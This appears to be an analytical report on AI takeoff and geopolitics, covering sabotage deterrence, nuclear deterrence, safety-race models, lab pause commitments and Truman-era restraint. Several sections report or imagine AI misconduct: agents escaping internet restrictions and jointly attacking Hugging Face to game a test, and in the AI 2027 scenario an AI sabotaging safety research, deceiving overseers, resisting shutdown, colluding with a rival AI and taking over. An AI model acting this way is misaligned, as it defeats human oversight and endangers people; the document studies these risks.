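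Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to agree on inspections and other forms of verification, and suggest watching specifically for AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier limit if necessary.

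An earlier limit would give rivals more time but also cause more false alarms. Developers themselves can't yet measure precisely how much AI speeds up their research, so a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell when that research no longer needed people.

Hendrycks and Khoja think rival states could feasibly disable a frontier AI project because it needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily hide them underground. They also think that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, and that improving it would take time and money away from research.

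Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would be enough. The alternative is an open strike, but the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. Sabotage may also only delay a project. If the leader is three months ahead and loses four months, its rival is then one month ahead and becomes the next target. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the arrangement to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will make advanced AI easier to build.

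Hendrycks and Khoja accept this limit. They hope MAIM will prevent a bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can set up something more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that states could also make sabotage more effective by keeping less AI infrastructure, so that a state which broke the rules would need longer to reach superintelligence.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether governments have the foresight to take measures as aggressive as sabotage. They also doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead in AI, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja, like Aschenbrenner, think a few months could be decisive once AI research is automated. They add that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their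 technology.

Preparing sabotage is much less risky than ordering it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a comparison. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so this is weak evidence about what a state would do to China or the United States.

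A government's willingness to act will depend partly on what it expects to happen if its rival wins. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts from the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. American leaders have given China some reason to think so. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet.

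Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because the state loses its project whether it stops the work itself or a rival sabotages it.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the leader and sabotage has an 80% chance of preventing it. Continuing is then worth 20 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the leader continues. Even if sabotage were certain to work, the leader would only be indifferent between continuing and stopping. The threat deters the leader if sabotage also does it more than 25 worth of other damage, or if rivals offer it something worth more than 20 for stopping, such as a share in safer AI.

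Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if the leader continued. The leader would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming research methods. If it ignored milder sabotage and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions before they did anything more drastic.

Critics also object that MAIM has no precise red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet no one has taken down its power grid. But an attack on a power grid is much easier to recognise than an excessive amount of automated research. A leader could cross a vague line without knowing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it.

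### Reassurance and resilience

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make an attack less tempting by showing adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to dominate them. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI should behave, or use hardware that prevents it from having certain capabilities. In the simple model of preventive war, a believable limit on how the leader uses its AI makes the coming shift in power smaller.

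Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer resilience, because a country that could withstand attacks by a rival with better AI would have less reason to sabotage the rival or race against it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

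Both approaches are safer than sabotage if they work, but the leader could abandon its restraint once it was strong enough. So Powell's problem remains unless rivals can verify the limits and the leader can't quickly remove them. Resilience depends less on trust, but governments would have to build it before takeoff or at least as fast as the leader's AI improved.

### Whether nuclear weapons limit any leader

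Even if no one stops the leading actor in AI in time, it may still be unable to impose its will on a country with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same RAND collection as Kreps and Brundage, uses North Korea as an example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Without them, it would have needed a powerful ally.

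Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, where they bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. So even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

This limit holds only while the weaker state could still retaliate after a surprise attack. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered three ways AI might remove that ability: finding and destroying all of a rival's weapons, disabling the networks that control them, and building much better missile defences. AI would probably help with each, but the attacker would need to be almost certain of success.

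Submarines are hard to find because they are quiet, the ocean is vast, and seawater blocks radar. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to destroy every submarine at the same time, without having tested its plan on the real target.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike, the attacker strikes only if the prize is worth more than:

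(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose a country has 12 submarines, the damage from retaliation is 1,000 and the strike costs 10. If the chance of destroying each submarine is independent of the others, the results are:

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all 12 | Prize needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 869 |
| 99% | 89% | 139 |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 22 |

Even with a 95% chance of destroying each submarine, the strike has only slightly better than even odds of success. The last few percentage points make a large difference, however, so deterrence could weaken quickly if AI made such attacks nearly perfect. The defender can respond by adding submarines. Having 24 instead of 12 raises the prize needed at 99% from 139 to about 285. The defender could also use decoys, jam sensors or move its land-based launchers more often, and many of these measures don't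 require advanced AI.

The same paper argues that deterrence fails in a race to AGI, because the leader's aligned AI would dominate the follower in every domain and leave it unable to strike back. Fearon disputes that assumption. A follower that had nuclear weapons before the race would still have them afterwards, unless the leader's AI could neutralise them.

### If the lead is very large

Estimates based on today's technology may not apply to a superintelligent system. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether such a system could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

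Fearon objects that if people may assume any ability that physics allows, no policy can protect against the threats they imagine. He adds that if AI could brainwash a country's leaders, nuclear weapons might not be among that country's five biggest problems. He prefers to look for limits. For example, no AI could predict which plan a general would choose if the general decided by a private coin toss. New weapons also need factories, and armed forces have to learn to use them.

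Nuclear deterrence is a barrier to conquest, but it offers little protection against persuasion or subversion. An actor that led in AI wouldn't need to destroy a rival's weapons if it could manipulate or replace the rival's government.

Nuclear deterrence also protects only what a state would risk nuclear war for. Winter-Levy gives territory and the survival of the regime as examples. A leader in AI might still take over most of the world economy, claim resources in space and dominate non-nuclear countries without provoking a nuclear response. The outcome wouldn't be fully unipolar while other nuclear states could resist, but they might have little influence beyond their own borders.

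How long rival states could resist depends on whether AI improves faster than they can adapt. Winter-Levy thinks a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods when a state's weapons are vulnerable and it hasn't yet responded. Rivals would notice new missile defences or large numbers of ocean sensors, but they might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected.

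Even then, the leader's government would have to trust that its AI had found every weapon, and would risk losing its own cities if the AI had missed any. The United States never used its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect testing, military planning and political caution to slow a state down even if its technology changes overnight. Nuclear weapons therefore make a quick conquest unlikely at most takeoff speeds, but they offer less protection if the leader's advantage is both very large and hidden.

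## The cost of safety and the loss of control

A leader can lose its advantage even if no rival attacks it and no government steps in, because making AI safe takes time. If the leader skips that work, it may stay ahead but lose control of its AI, which could then become the dominant actor instead of the developer.

### How safety work uses up a lead

Suppose the leading developer needs twelve months to build superintelligent AI, including three months of safety work. Its rival starts four months later but skips the safety work, so it needs only nine months. The rival finishes one month after the leader, so the safety work has cut the lead from four months to one.

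If takeoff makes development four times as fast and safety work speeds up equally, safety work delays the leader by only about three weeks. If it still takes three calendar months, the delay is as long as before. The table also covers the case where the lead itself shrinks as research accelerates.

| | Lead stays at four months | Lead shrinks to one month |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work takes three weeks | More than three months left | About a week left |
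| Safety work takes three months | One month left | Rival finishes two months earlier |

A faster takeoff can therefore make the burden of safety work much lighter or much harder to bear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason to expect safety work to speed up less than development. Once AI automates research, it might also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and it might be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic wants developers to examine such evidence very carefully, which would take people time.

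Safety can also reduce performance. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a fictional American company called OpenBrain replaces an AI that makes research 70 times as fast with a more transparent one that makes it only 20 times as fast. For each month it uses the safer AI, OpenBrain loses about three weeks of the progress it would otherwise have made. The losses continue until the company finds a safe design that works as well as the unsafe one.

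The lead shrinks only if rivals spend less time on safety than the leader does. If both developers in the first example spent three months on it, the leader would still be four months ahead. A joint slowdown by the United States and China, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, relies on the same principle.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing developers would choose. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

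A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ represents how much the race depends on skill. The larger it is, the less a team gains by skipping precautions.

The model looks for an equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its victory is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

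s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between n AI teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Here μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race, and e is how much each team objects to a rival winning. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%, because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from making its own victory dangerous.

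The risk also depends on what teams know. The formulas in the paper give these results when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks to compensate. When they know everyone's, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

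More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its advantage over the second team. When e is 1, the leader gives up its whole advantage for safety, and any further precautions would let a rival that took none overtake it.

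The leader can choose a higher safety level when its rivals are less hostile. If e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety level below 0.3. Victory would then be worth less to it than letting the leader win, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

In all three cases, the most capable team still finishes first, but competition over safety makes it more likely to lose control of its AI. This order holds only if every team responds as the model predicts. A leader that insisted on more safety than its equilibrium level could lose the race.

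Takeoff speed doesn't appear in the model, but it could affect the result in two ways. If a faster takeoff shortens everything except safety work, skipping that work saves a larger share of the total time (57% instead of 25% in the first example). This resembles a lower μ and makes skipping safety work more tempting. But if faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger capability gap, Δ rises and the leader can do more safety work and still stay ahead.

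The result about information applies to teams that can see each other's capabilities but can't make their own precautions depend on what their rivals do, so it doesn't mean that transparency is always dangerous. Under Plan A, countries would also inspect each other's projects and enforce limits. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, mergers and agreements could help teams avoid a race to the bottom.

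### Anthropic's promise to pause if it is ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and it made no exception for a close race. In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, a promise to delay depends on what competitors are doing.

Anthropic's main promise applies if it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

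Under a second promise, if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since that would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

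Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always have revised the earlier promise. The old policy was therefore less binding than it looked. An April revision of the new policy said that Anthropic might also pause in circumstances its two promises don't cover. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but does not commit to it.

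Anthropic's main promise resembles the model's result for public capabilities, where a larger lead allows more safety. With the example's four-month lead, three months of safety work would leave one month, and Anthropic would have to decide whether that was still significant. The median AI model to top Epoch AI's index has held first place for only about seven weeks, so the promise might rarely apply for long.

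### The pauses of 2026

Developers paused some work in 2026, mostly because their AI had misbehaved. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

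On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

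A company that delays a release loses sales but can still use the model for its own research. Stopping training and tool use slows that research too, so the wider September pause probably threatened OpenAI's position more than the cancelled release did.

There is little sign that rivals caught up because of these pauses. On 7 September, after the August pause, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index, with 53 points each. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. OpenAI's wider pause can't explain that change, because Anthropic released the model on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to the pause. Chinese developers were still well behind in October, when Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.

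These rankings are weak evidence that a company can pause without falling far behind. The pauses were short, Anthropic had paused some of its own work too, and a delay in training mostly affects models that come out months later. The rankings also compare released models, which may differ from what the companies have internally.

The pauses also suggest that doing less safety work does not always save a leader time. OpenAI lost time because its precautions had failed. If more safety work beforehand would have prevented the incidents, it might have taken less time than the pauses did.

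In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. That step is also the easiest for one company to take without losing its lead, whereas the other two depend on rivals and governments.

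### When the AI becomes the dominant actor

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI systems, not their developers, as the poles in a unipolar or multipolar world. If a single AI dominates, humanity's safety depends on whether that AI is aligned. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single dominant AI would then have a 10% chance of being safe. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side and could form coalitions with others.

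They tentatively conclude that several AIs would be safer than one, though a long war between the AIs could also kill people. The argument depends on whether the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent. If each of ten AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65% if those chances are independent, but only 10% if the AIs all succeed or fail together. Developers that copied each other's training methods might well repeat each other's mistakes.

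An AI that escapes its developer's computers doesn't automatically become dominant. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up scenario to *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 regards copying itself to outside computers as a last resort because it would have little computing power there and no powerful allies.

An AI could gain more by staying inside the leading company. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and does most of its research, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than the company. If the plan worked, the AI would gain OpenBrain's chips, lead over rivals and influence with the government, while outsiders might still think OpenBrain was in charge.

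Many of the factors that could help a company dominate would also help an AI that had taken control of that company. The AI would also benefit from a fast takeoff, because people would have less time to find evidence of its disloyalty before relying on it more heavily.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings that share the same early takeoff. By September 2027, about 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working at OpenBrain, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind, which at OpenBrain's pace equals nearly nine years of ordinary progress.

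OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they slightly disrupt its internal processing, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. But the evidence isn't conclusive, and a pause could give China the lead.

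In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI. The US government uses the AI throughout the military and in policymaking, partly because of the race with China. The AI helps build a large robot economy and, once there are enough robots, releases a biological weapon that kills everyone. The AI is then the dominant actor, although OpenBrain never chose to give up control.

In the other ending, a committee of company leaders and officials votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, and brings in outside experts. The experts question isolated copies, which contradict each other's lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which is slower but more transparent.

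In this ending, safety work uses up OpenBrain's whole lead, and by December DeepCent has AI of similar ability. But the president has already used emergency powers to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, which is five times DeepCent's 10% share instead of twice.

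OpenBrain builds an aligned AI by January and regains the lead by February, when its AI makes research 200 times as fast, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's. The committee now controls the strongest AI and mostly uses its power in ways that benefit the world, but some members had considered seizing power for themselves.

The same early takeoff therefore ends with either an AI or a small group of people in control, depending on a vote that two members could have reversed. Takeoff speed doesn't explain that difference, but it helps explain why the decision is so hard, since OpenBrain would lose years' worth of ordinary progress by delaying a few weeks.

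The scenario illustrates how a safety decision could matter, but it can't show how likely either ending is. The slowdown ending requires the safety work to succeed within about three months and the government to supply more chips. If aligning the AI had taken a year, DeepCent might have finished first with an AI it couldn't control. The AI Futures Project prefers slowing down to racing, but it doesn't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

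### When many AIs act as one

Counting developers or copies of an AI can give the wrong number of actors. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, but together they try to preserve the group and increase its influence. Because they share goals and act together, they amount to one actor. They coordinate much worse once OpenBrain cuts off their shared memory.

OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that many AIs can act together without authorisation. METR's investigation of their attack on Hugging Face found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident is much weaker evidence that AIs would stay united behind a long-term plan, because about 500 of the agents did not join and METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to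 find out how a test was scored.

AIs with different goals might also unite by striking a bargain. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space. OpenBrain's AI accepts, and the two design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce their agreement. They disguise the deal as a peace treaty, under which both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1.

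The deal doesn't need to cover every chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, anyone who wanted to break the agreement would first have to defeat the AI enforcing it at home. The two original AIs still have different goals, but there is now a single authority that neither can easily overrule. It would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though neither side had conquered the other.

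*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a closer race that ends in a similar bargain. Two American companies are one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, joins forces with DeepCent's AI and later releases its weights publicly. More than a dozen countries start using it. The two AIs then negotiate with Elara-3, the aligned AI of an American company that has absorbed its rivals.

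Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, but the deal gives them three quarters of the resources in space. They get this much because Elara-3 wants to avoid a war that would kill many people. An aligned AI could therefore be at a disadvantage when bargaining with an AI that cares less about human lives.

In this scenario, having several close competitors at the start doesn't keep power divided between their AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs can't avoid conflict through bargaining. If AIs can make binding deals, a follower that couldn't build a defence in time might still survive because the leader prefers a bargain to a fight.

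A fast takeoff might make such deals easier by letting AIs design reliable enforcement sooner, but they would still need to install it on enough hardware. In the follow-up scenario, making the new chips takes nearly a year, and until then the agreement could collapse at any time. Even very capable AIs might therefore need months to become a single actor.

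## A leader that declines to dominate

An actor could keep its lead, control its AI and be able to overpower every rival, yet leave them alone. How safe those rivals were would depend on the leader's reasons for holding back, which fall into four groups:

- **Moral or constitutional objection.** The leader thinks domination is wrong, or its own laws forbid it. Forethought points out that shutting other democracies out of trade so that the United States could dominate would conflict with values many Americans hold.
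- **Doubt about success.** The leader isn't sure it would win, and failure could be disastrous.
- **Internal division.** The people who would have to cooperate disagree, or fear what would happen to them afterwards.
- **Gain from trade or sharing.** The leader expects to do better by dealing with independent countries than by ruling them.

### How large the American nuclear monopoly was

The main historical case is the period from August 1945 to August 1949, which Gordin (2010) describes as the only time when just one nation, the United States, could explode nuclear bombs. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) calls the country the undisputed world power of the period, since much of Europe was in ruins and the Soviet Union was rebuilding.

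But the United States had few atomic bombs. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) lists 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The Soviet army, meanwhile, could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

In May 1949, a military committee reported on the likely effects of bombing 70 Soviet cities, more targets than there had been bombs the year before. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), the committee expected the attack to destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry without much weakening the public's will to fight, and thought it might even unite the population. The war plan that followed assumed the Western allies would lose most of Western Europe and have to fight their way back, much as they had in the Second World War.

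Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, concludes that neither side's planners thought in those years that the bomb alone could win a world war. The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States less bargaining power than it had hoped. Stalin became less willing to compromise because he feared that seeming weak would invite more pressure. The United States therefore probably never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

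### Why the United States didn't attack

Some Americans did want to attack before the Soviet Union had its own bombs. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's air power before it could strike was a form of defence. In December 1947, a board that had studied nuclear tests recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to President Truman and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

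Gentile gives two reasons why preventive war never became official policy. Americans believed their country shouldn't strike first, and it was unclear whether hostile Soviet statements, or even a Soviet bomb, would justify an attack. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." When Anderson publicly recommended a preventive war in 1950, the Air Force removed him from his post.

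Truman also had a strong moral objection to the bomb. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, military leaders asked him to transfer the bombs to them from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Truman told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people (Wellerstein, 2025). Two days later, he told his cabinet he had refused the request.

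Truman refused ten months before the report on the 70 cities, so the doubts in it can't explain his decision. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein traces Truman's attitude to August 1945, when he learned that Hiroshima was a city, not the military base he had believed it to be. But in September 1948, Truman told military leaders that he would use the bomb if he had to. His refusal to hand over bombs is also weaker evidence than rejecting a detailed plan for preventive war would be. In *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Ross finds Wellerstein's book less thorough on 1945–1950 than on the bombing of Japan or the Korean War.

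The government also misjudged how much time it had. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes forecasts of when other countries would get the bomb as a crucial influence on American policy. The CIA had thought the first Soviet test would probably come several years later than it did, so officials may have seen less need to decide on an attack while the monopoly lasted.

*Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) warns that scholars of nuclear policy find it hard to separate explanation from advocacy. In Truman's case, moral objection and doubt both favoured restraint, so we can't tell whether his conscience alone would have restrained him if his generals had promised a quick and certain victory.

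### Where the comparison with AI fails

Truman objected mainly to killing civilians. A leader in AI might be able to disable its rivals' weapons by hacking, or outgrow their economies. Neither would necessarily kill anyone, so someone who shared Truman's horror of the bomb might accept a bloodless takeover.

Truman could also keep the bombs away from people who wanted to use them, because the country didn't need them in peacetime. A developer uses its best AI every day for research and business. It can't lock the system away without giving up those uses, and the people who run the system might be able to use it for other purposes.

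If an AI makes the decision, it may lack the human inhibitions that Bostrom described. *Superintelligence* mentions bounded utility functions as one possible restraint, meaning goals for which more resources eventually stop making a difference. A person with a comfortable life may gain little from extra resources, but an AI that wanted to make as many copies of something as possible would always gain from them.

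Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AIs bounded goals, or making them care much more about the near future than the distant future. Ruling alone would then be worth little more to them than sharing power. But developers would need to know how to give an AI such goals reliably, which is part of the alignment problem.

### The choice as a gamble

A formula captures Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's test of whether a leader would attack. Let p be the leader's own estimate of its chance of victory, V the value of victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. The leader attacks if:

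pV + (1 − p)F > N

If victory is worth more than not attacking, the leader attacks when p is above (N − F)/(V − F).

Suppose the leader values victory at 100 and leaving its rivals alone at 70. A failed attack is worth −200, because it could lead to nuclear retaliation. The leader will then attack only if it is more than 90% confident of victory. If it puts its chance at 60%, attacking is worth 60 − 80 = −20, so it holds back. If a fast takeoff raises its confidence to 95%, attacking is worth 95 − 10 = 85, so it attacks, even though its values haven't changed.

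Other reasons for restraint change the values instead of the leader's confidence:

| Reason for restraint | Victory | No attack | Failed attack | Confidence needed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only doubt about success | 100 | 70 | −200 | 90% |
| A one-in-five chance that insiders take all the gains from victory | 80 | 70 | −200 | 96% |
| Larger gains from trade with independent rivals | 100 | 90 | −200 | 97% |
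| A moral objection that makes any attack worth 40 less | 60 | 70 | −240 | Never attacks |

When the leader is 95% confident, doubt alone no longer restrains it, but any one of the other three reasons still would. At 99%, only the moral objection would restrain it.

A fast takeoff doesn't always make a leader more confident, though. The leader's systems would be new, it might have no safe way to test an attack, and its information about its rivals could soon be out of date. The leader might then hold back even if an attack would have succeeded.

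### Which reasons survive a very large advantage

A leader that knows it is very far ahead has little doubt that an attempt to dominate would succeed. A lead that large may also weaken its other reasons for restraint.

Trade matters less to the leader once its own robots can make what it used to buy. Davidson expects large gains from trade at first, and these could restrain the leader for years if the robots took that long to build, even if its AI improved within months.

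Internal division could also fade. Today, a government that wants to dominate needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and companies, some of whom may refuse. If obedient AI could do their work, the government would need far fewer people's cooperation.

A moral objection lasts longer if the leader objects to ruling other people at all, not just to killing them. If a bloodless takeover reduced the weight of the moral objection in the example from 40 to 5, the leader would attack once it was more than 92% confident. A leader with a constitutional objection might also hold back at any level of confidence, but only if courts, legislators or officials could still stop it from breaking the law.

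A very large advantage can also make a leader more restrained, by making it safe and rich enough to want little more. If leaving its rivals alone were worth 99 instead of 70, the leader would need to be 99.7% confident of success before it attacked. This wouldn't restrain a leader with unlimited ambitions, or one that worried about what its rivals might do in the distant future.

### Advantages that pass unused

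In a gradual takeoff, several actors might each have a decisive advantage at different times and not use it because they weren't certain they had it. Two might even have a decisive advantage at the same time, if whichever attacked first would win.

Suppose each leader stays ahead for seven weeks but needs ten weeks to check that an attack would succeed. No leader becomes confident in time, so power stays divided even though several actors could have taken it. The delay would no longer keep power divided if AI let leaders finish checking within seven weeks.

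Frequent changes of leader also create more opportunities for someone to attack. If five actors lead in turn and each independently has a 10% chance of using its advantage, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

### Whether restraint can last

Even if today's leader holds back, its successors may not. If ten successive leaders of a country each have a 10% chance of deciding to dominate, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

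American restraint during the monopoly had to last only four years, under one president. Truman's successor, Eisenhower, was more willing to consider using nuclear weapons. In February 1953, he told his National Security Council that the United States should consider using smaller ones in Korea. Holloway also quotes him as saying in March that the taboo on nuclear weapons "would have to be destroyed". He didn't use them in Korea either, but by then the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too. If the monopoly had lasted until 1953, Eisenhower would have decided how to use it.

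Truman's way of preventing nuclear war may also have made restraint depend more on his successors. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, quotes Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman concentrated responsibility for the weapons in the presidency to make sure no one used them again. But that arrangement also lets a less reluctant president order their use alone. If a company or government gave one person the final say over its most powerful AI, its restraint would likewise depend on whoever held that position.

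A small group could also seize control and, as Davidson suggests, block trade that helps other countries catch up. He adds that the group could use obedient AI to automate the government and much of the economy. A coup could therefore remove constitutional limits, internal division and the restraining effect of trade all at once.

The risk from successors is greatest if the leader keeps its advantage indefinitely. It is smaller if rivals will soon catch up, as the Soviet Union did, or if the leader uses its time ahead to make domination harder for everyone. For example, it could help other countries defend themselves, or give them switches that can shut down its data centres. But the more of its advantage the leader gives away, the less it can do to stop someone else from trying to dominate.

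### Promises to share power or benefits

The United States broke an early promise to share nuclear technology with Britain. In 1944, President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to collaborate fully on atomic energy after the war. Roosevelt died the next year, and in 1946 Congress passed, and Truman signed, a law that ended most of this collaboration. The United States also offered international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan, but the offer lapsed when the Soviet Union refused the terms.

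AI developers have made similar broad promises. OpenAI's Charter commits it to using any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and both the Charter and Altman's 2026 principles oppose concentrating power. Neither document gives outsiders a way to enforce them.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was more concrete, because the company wrote it into its legal structure and any profit above the cap would have gone to its non-profit parent. But OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The law allowed officials in California and Delaware to obtain some conditions before they let the restructuring go ahead, but it didn't preserve the cap.

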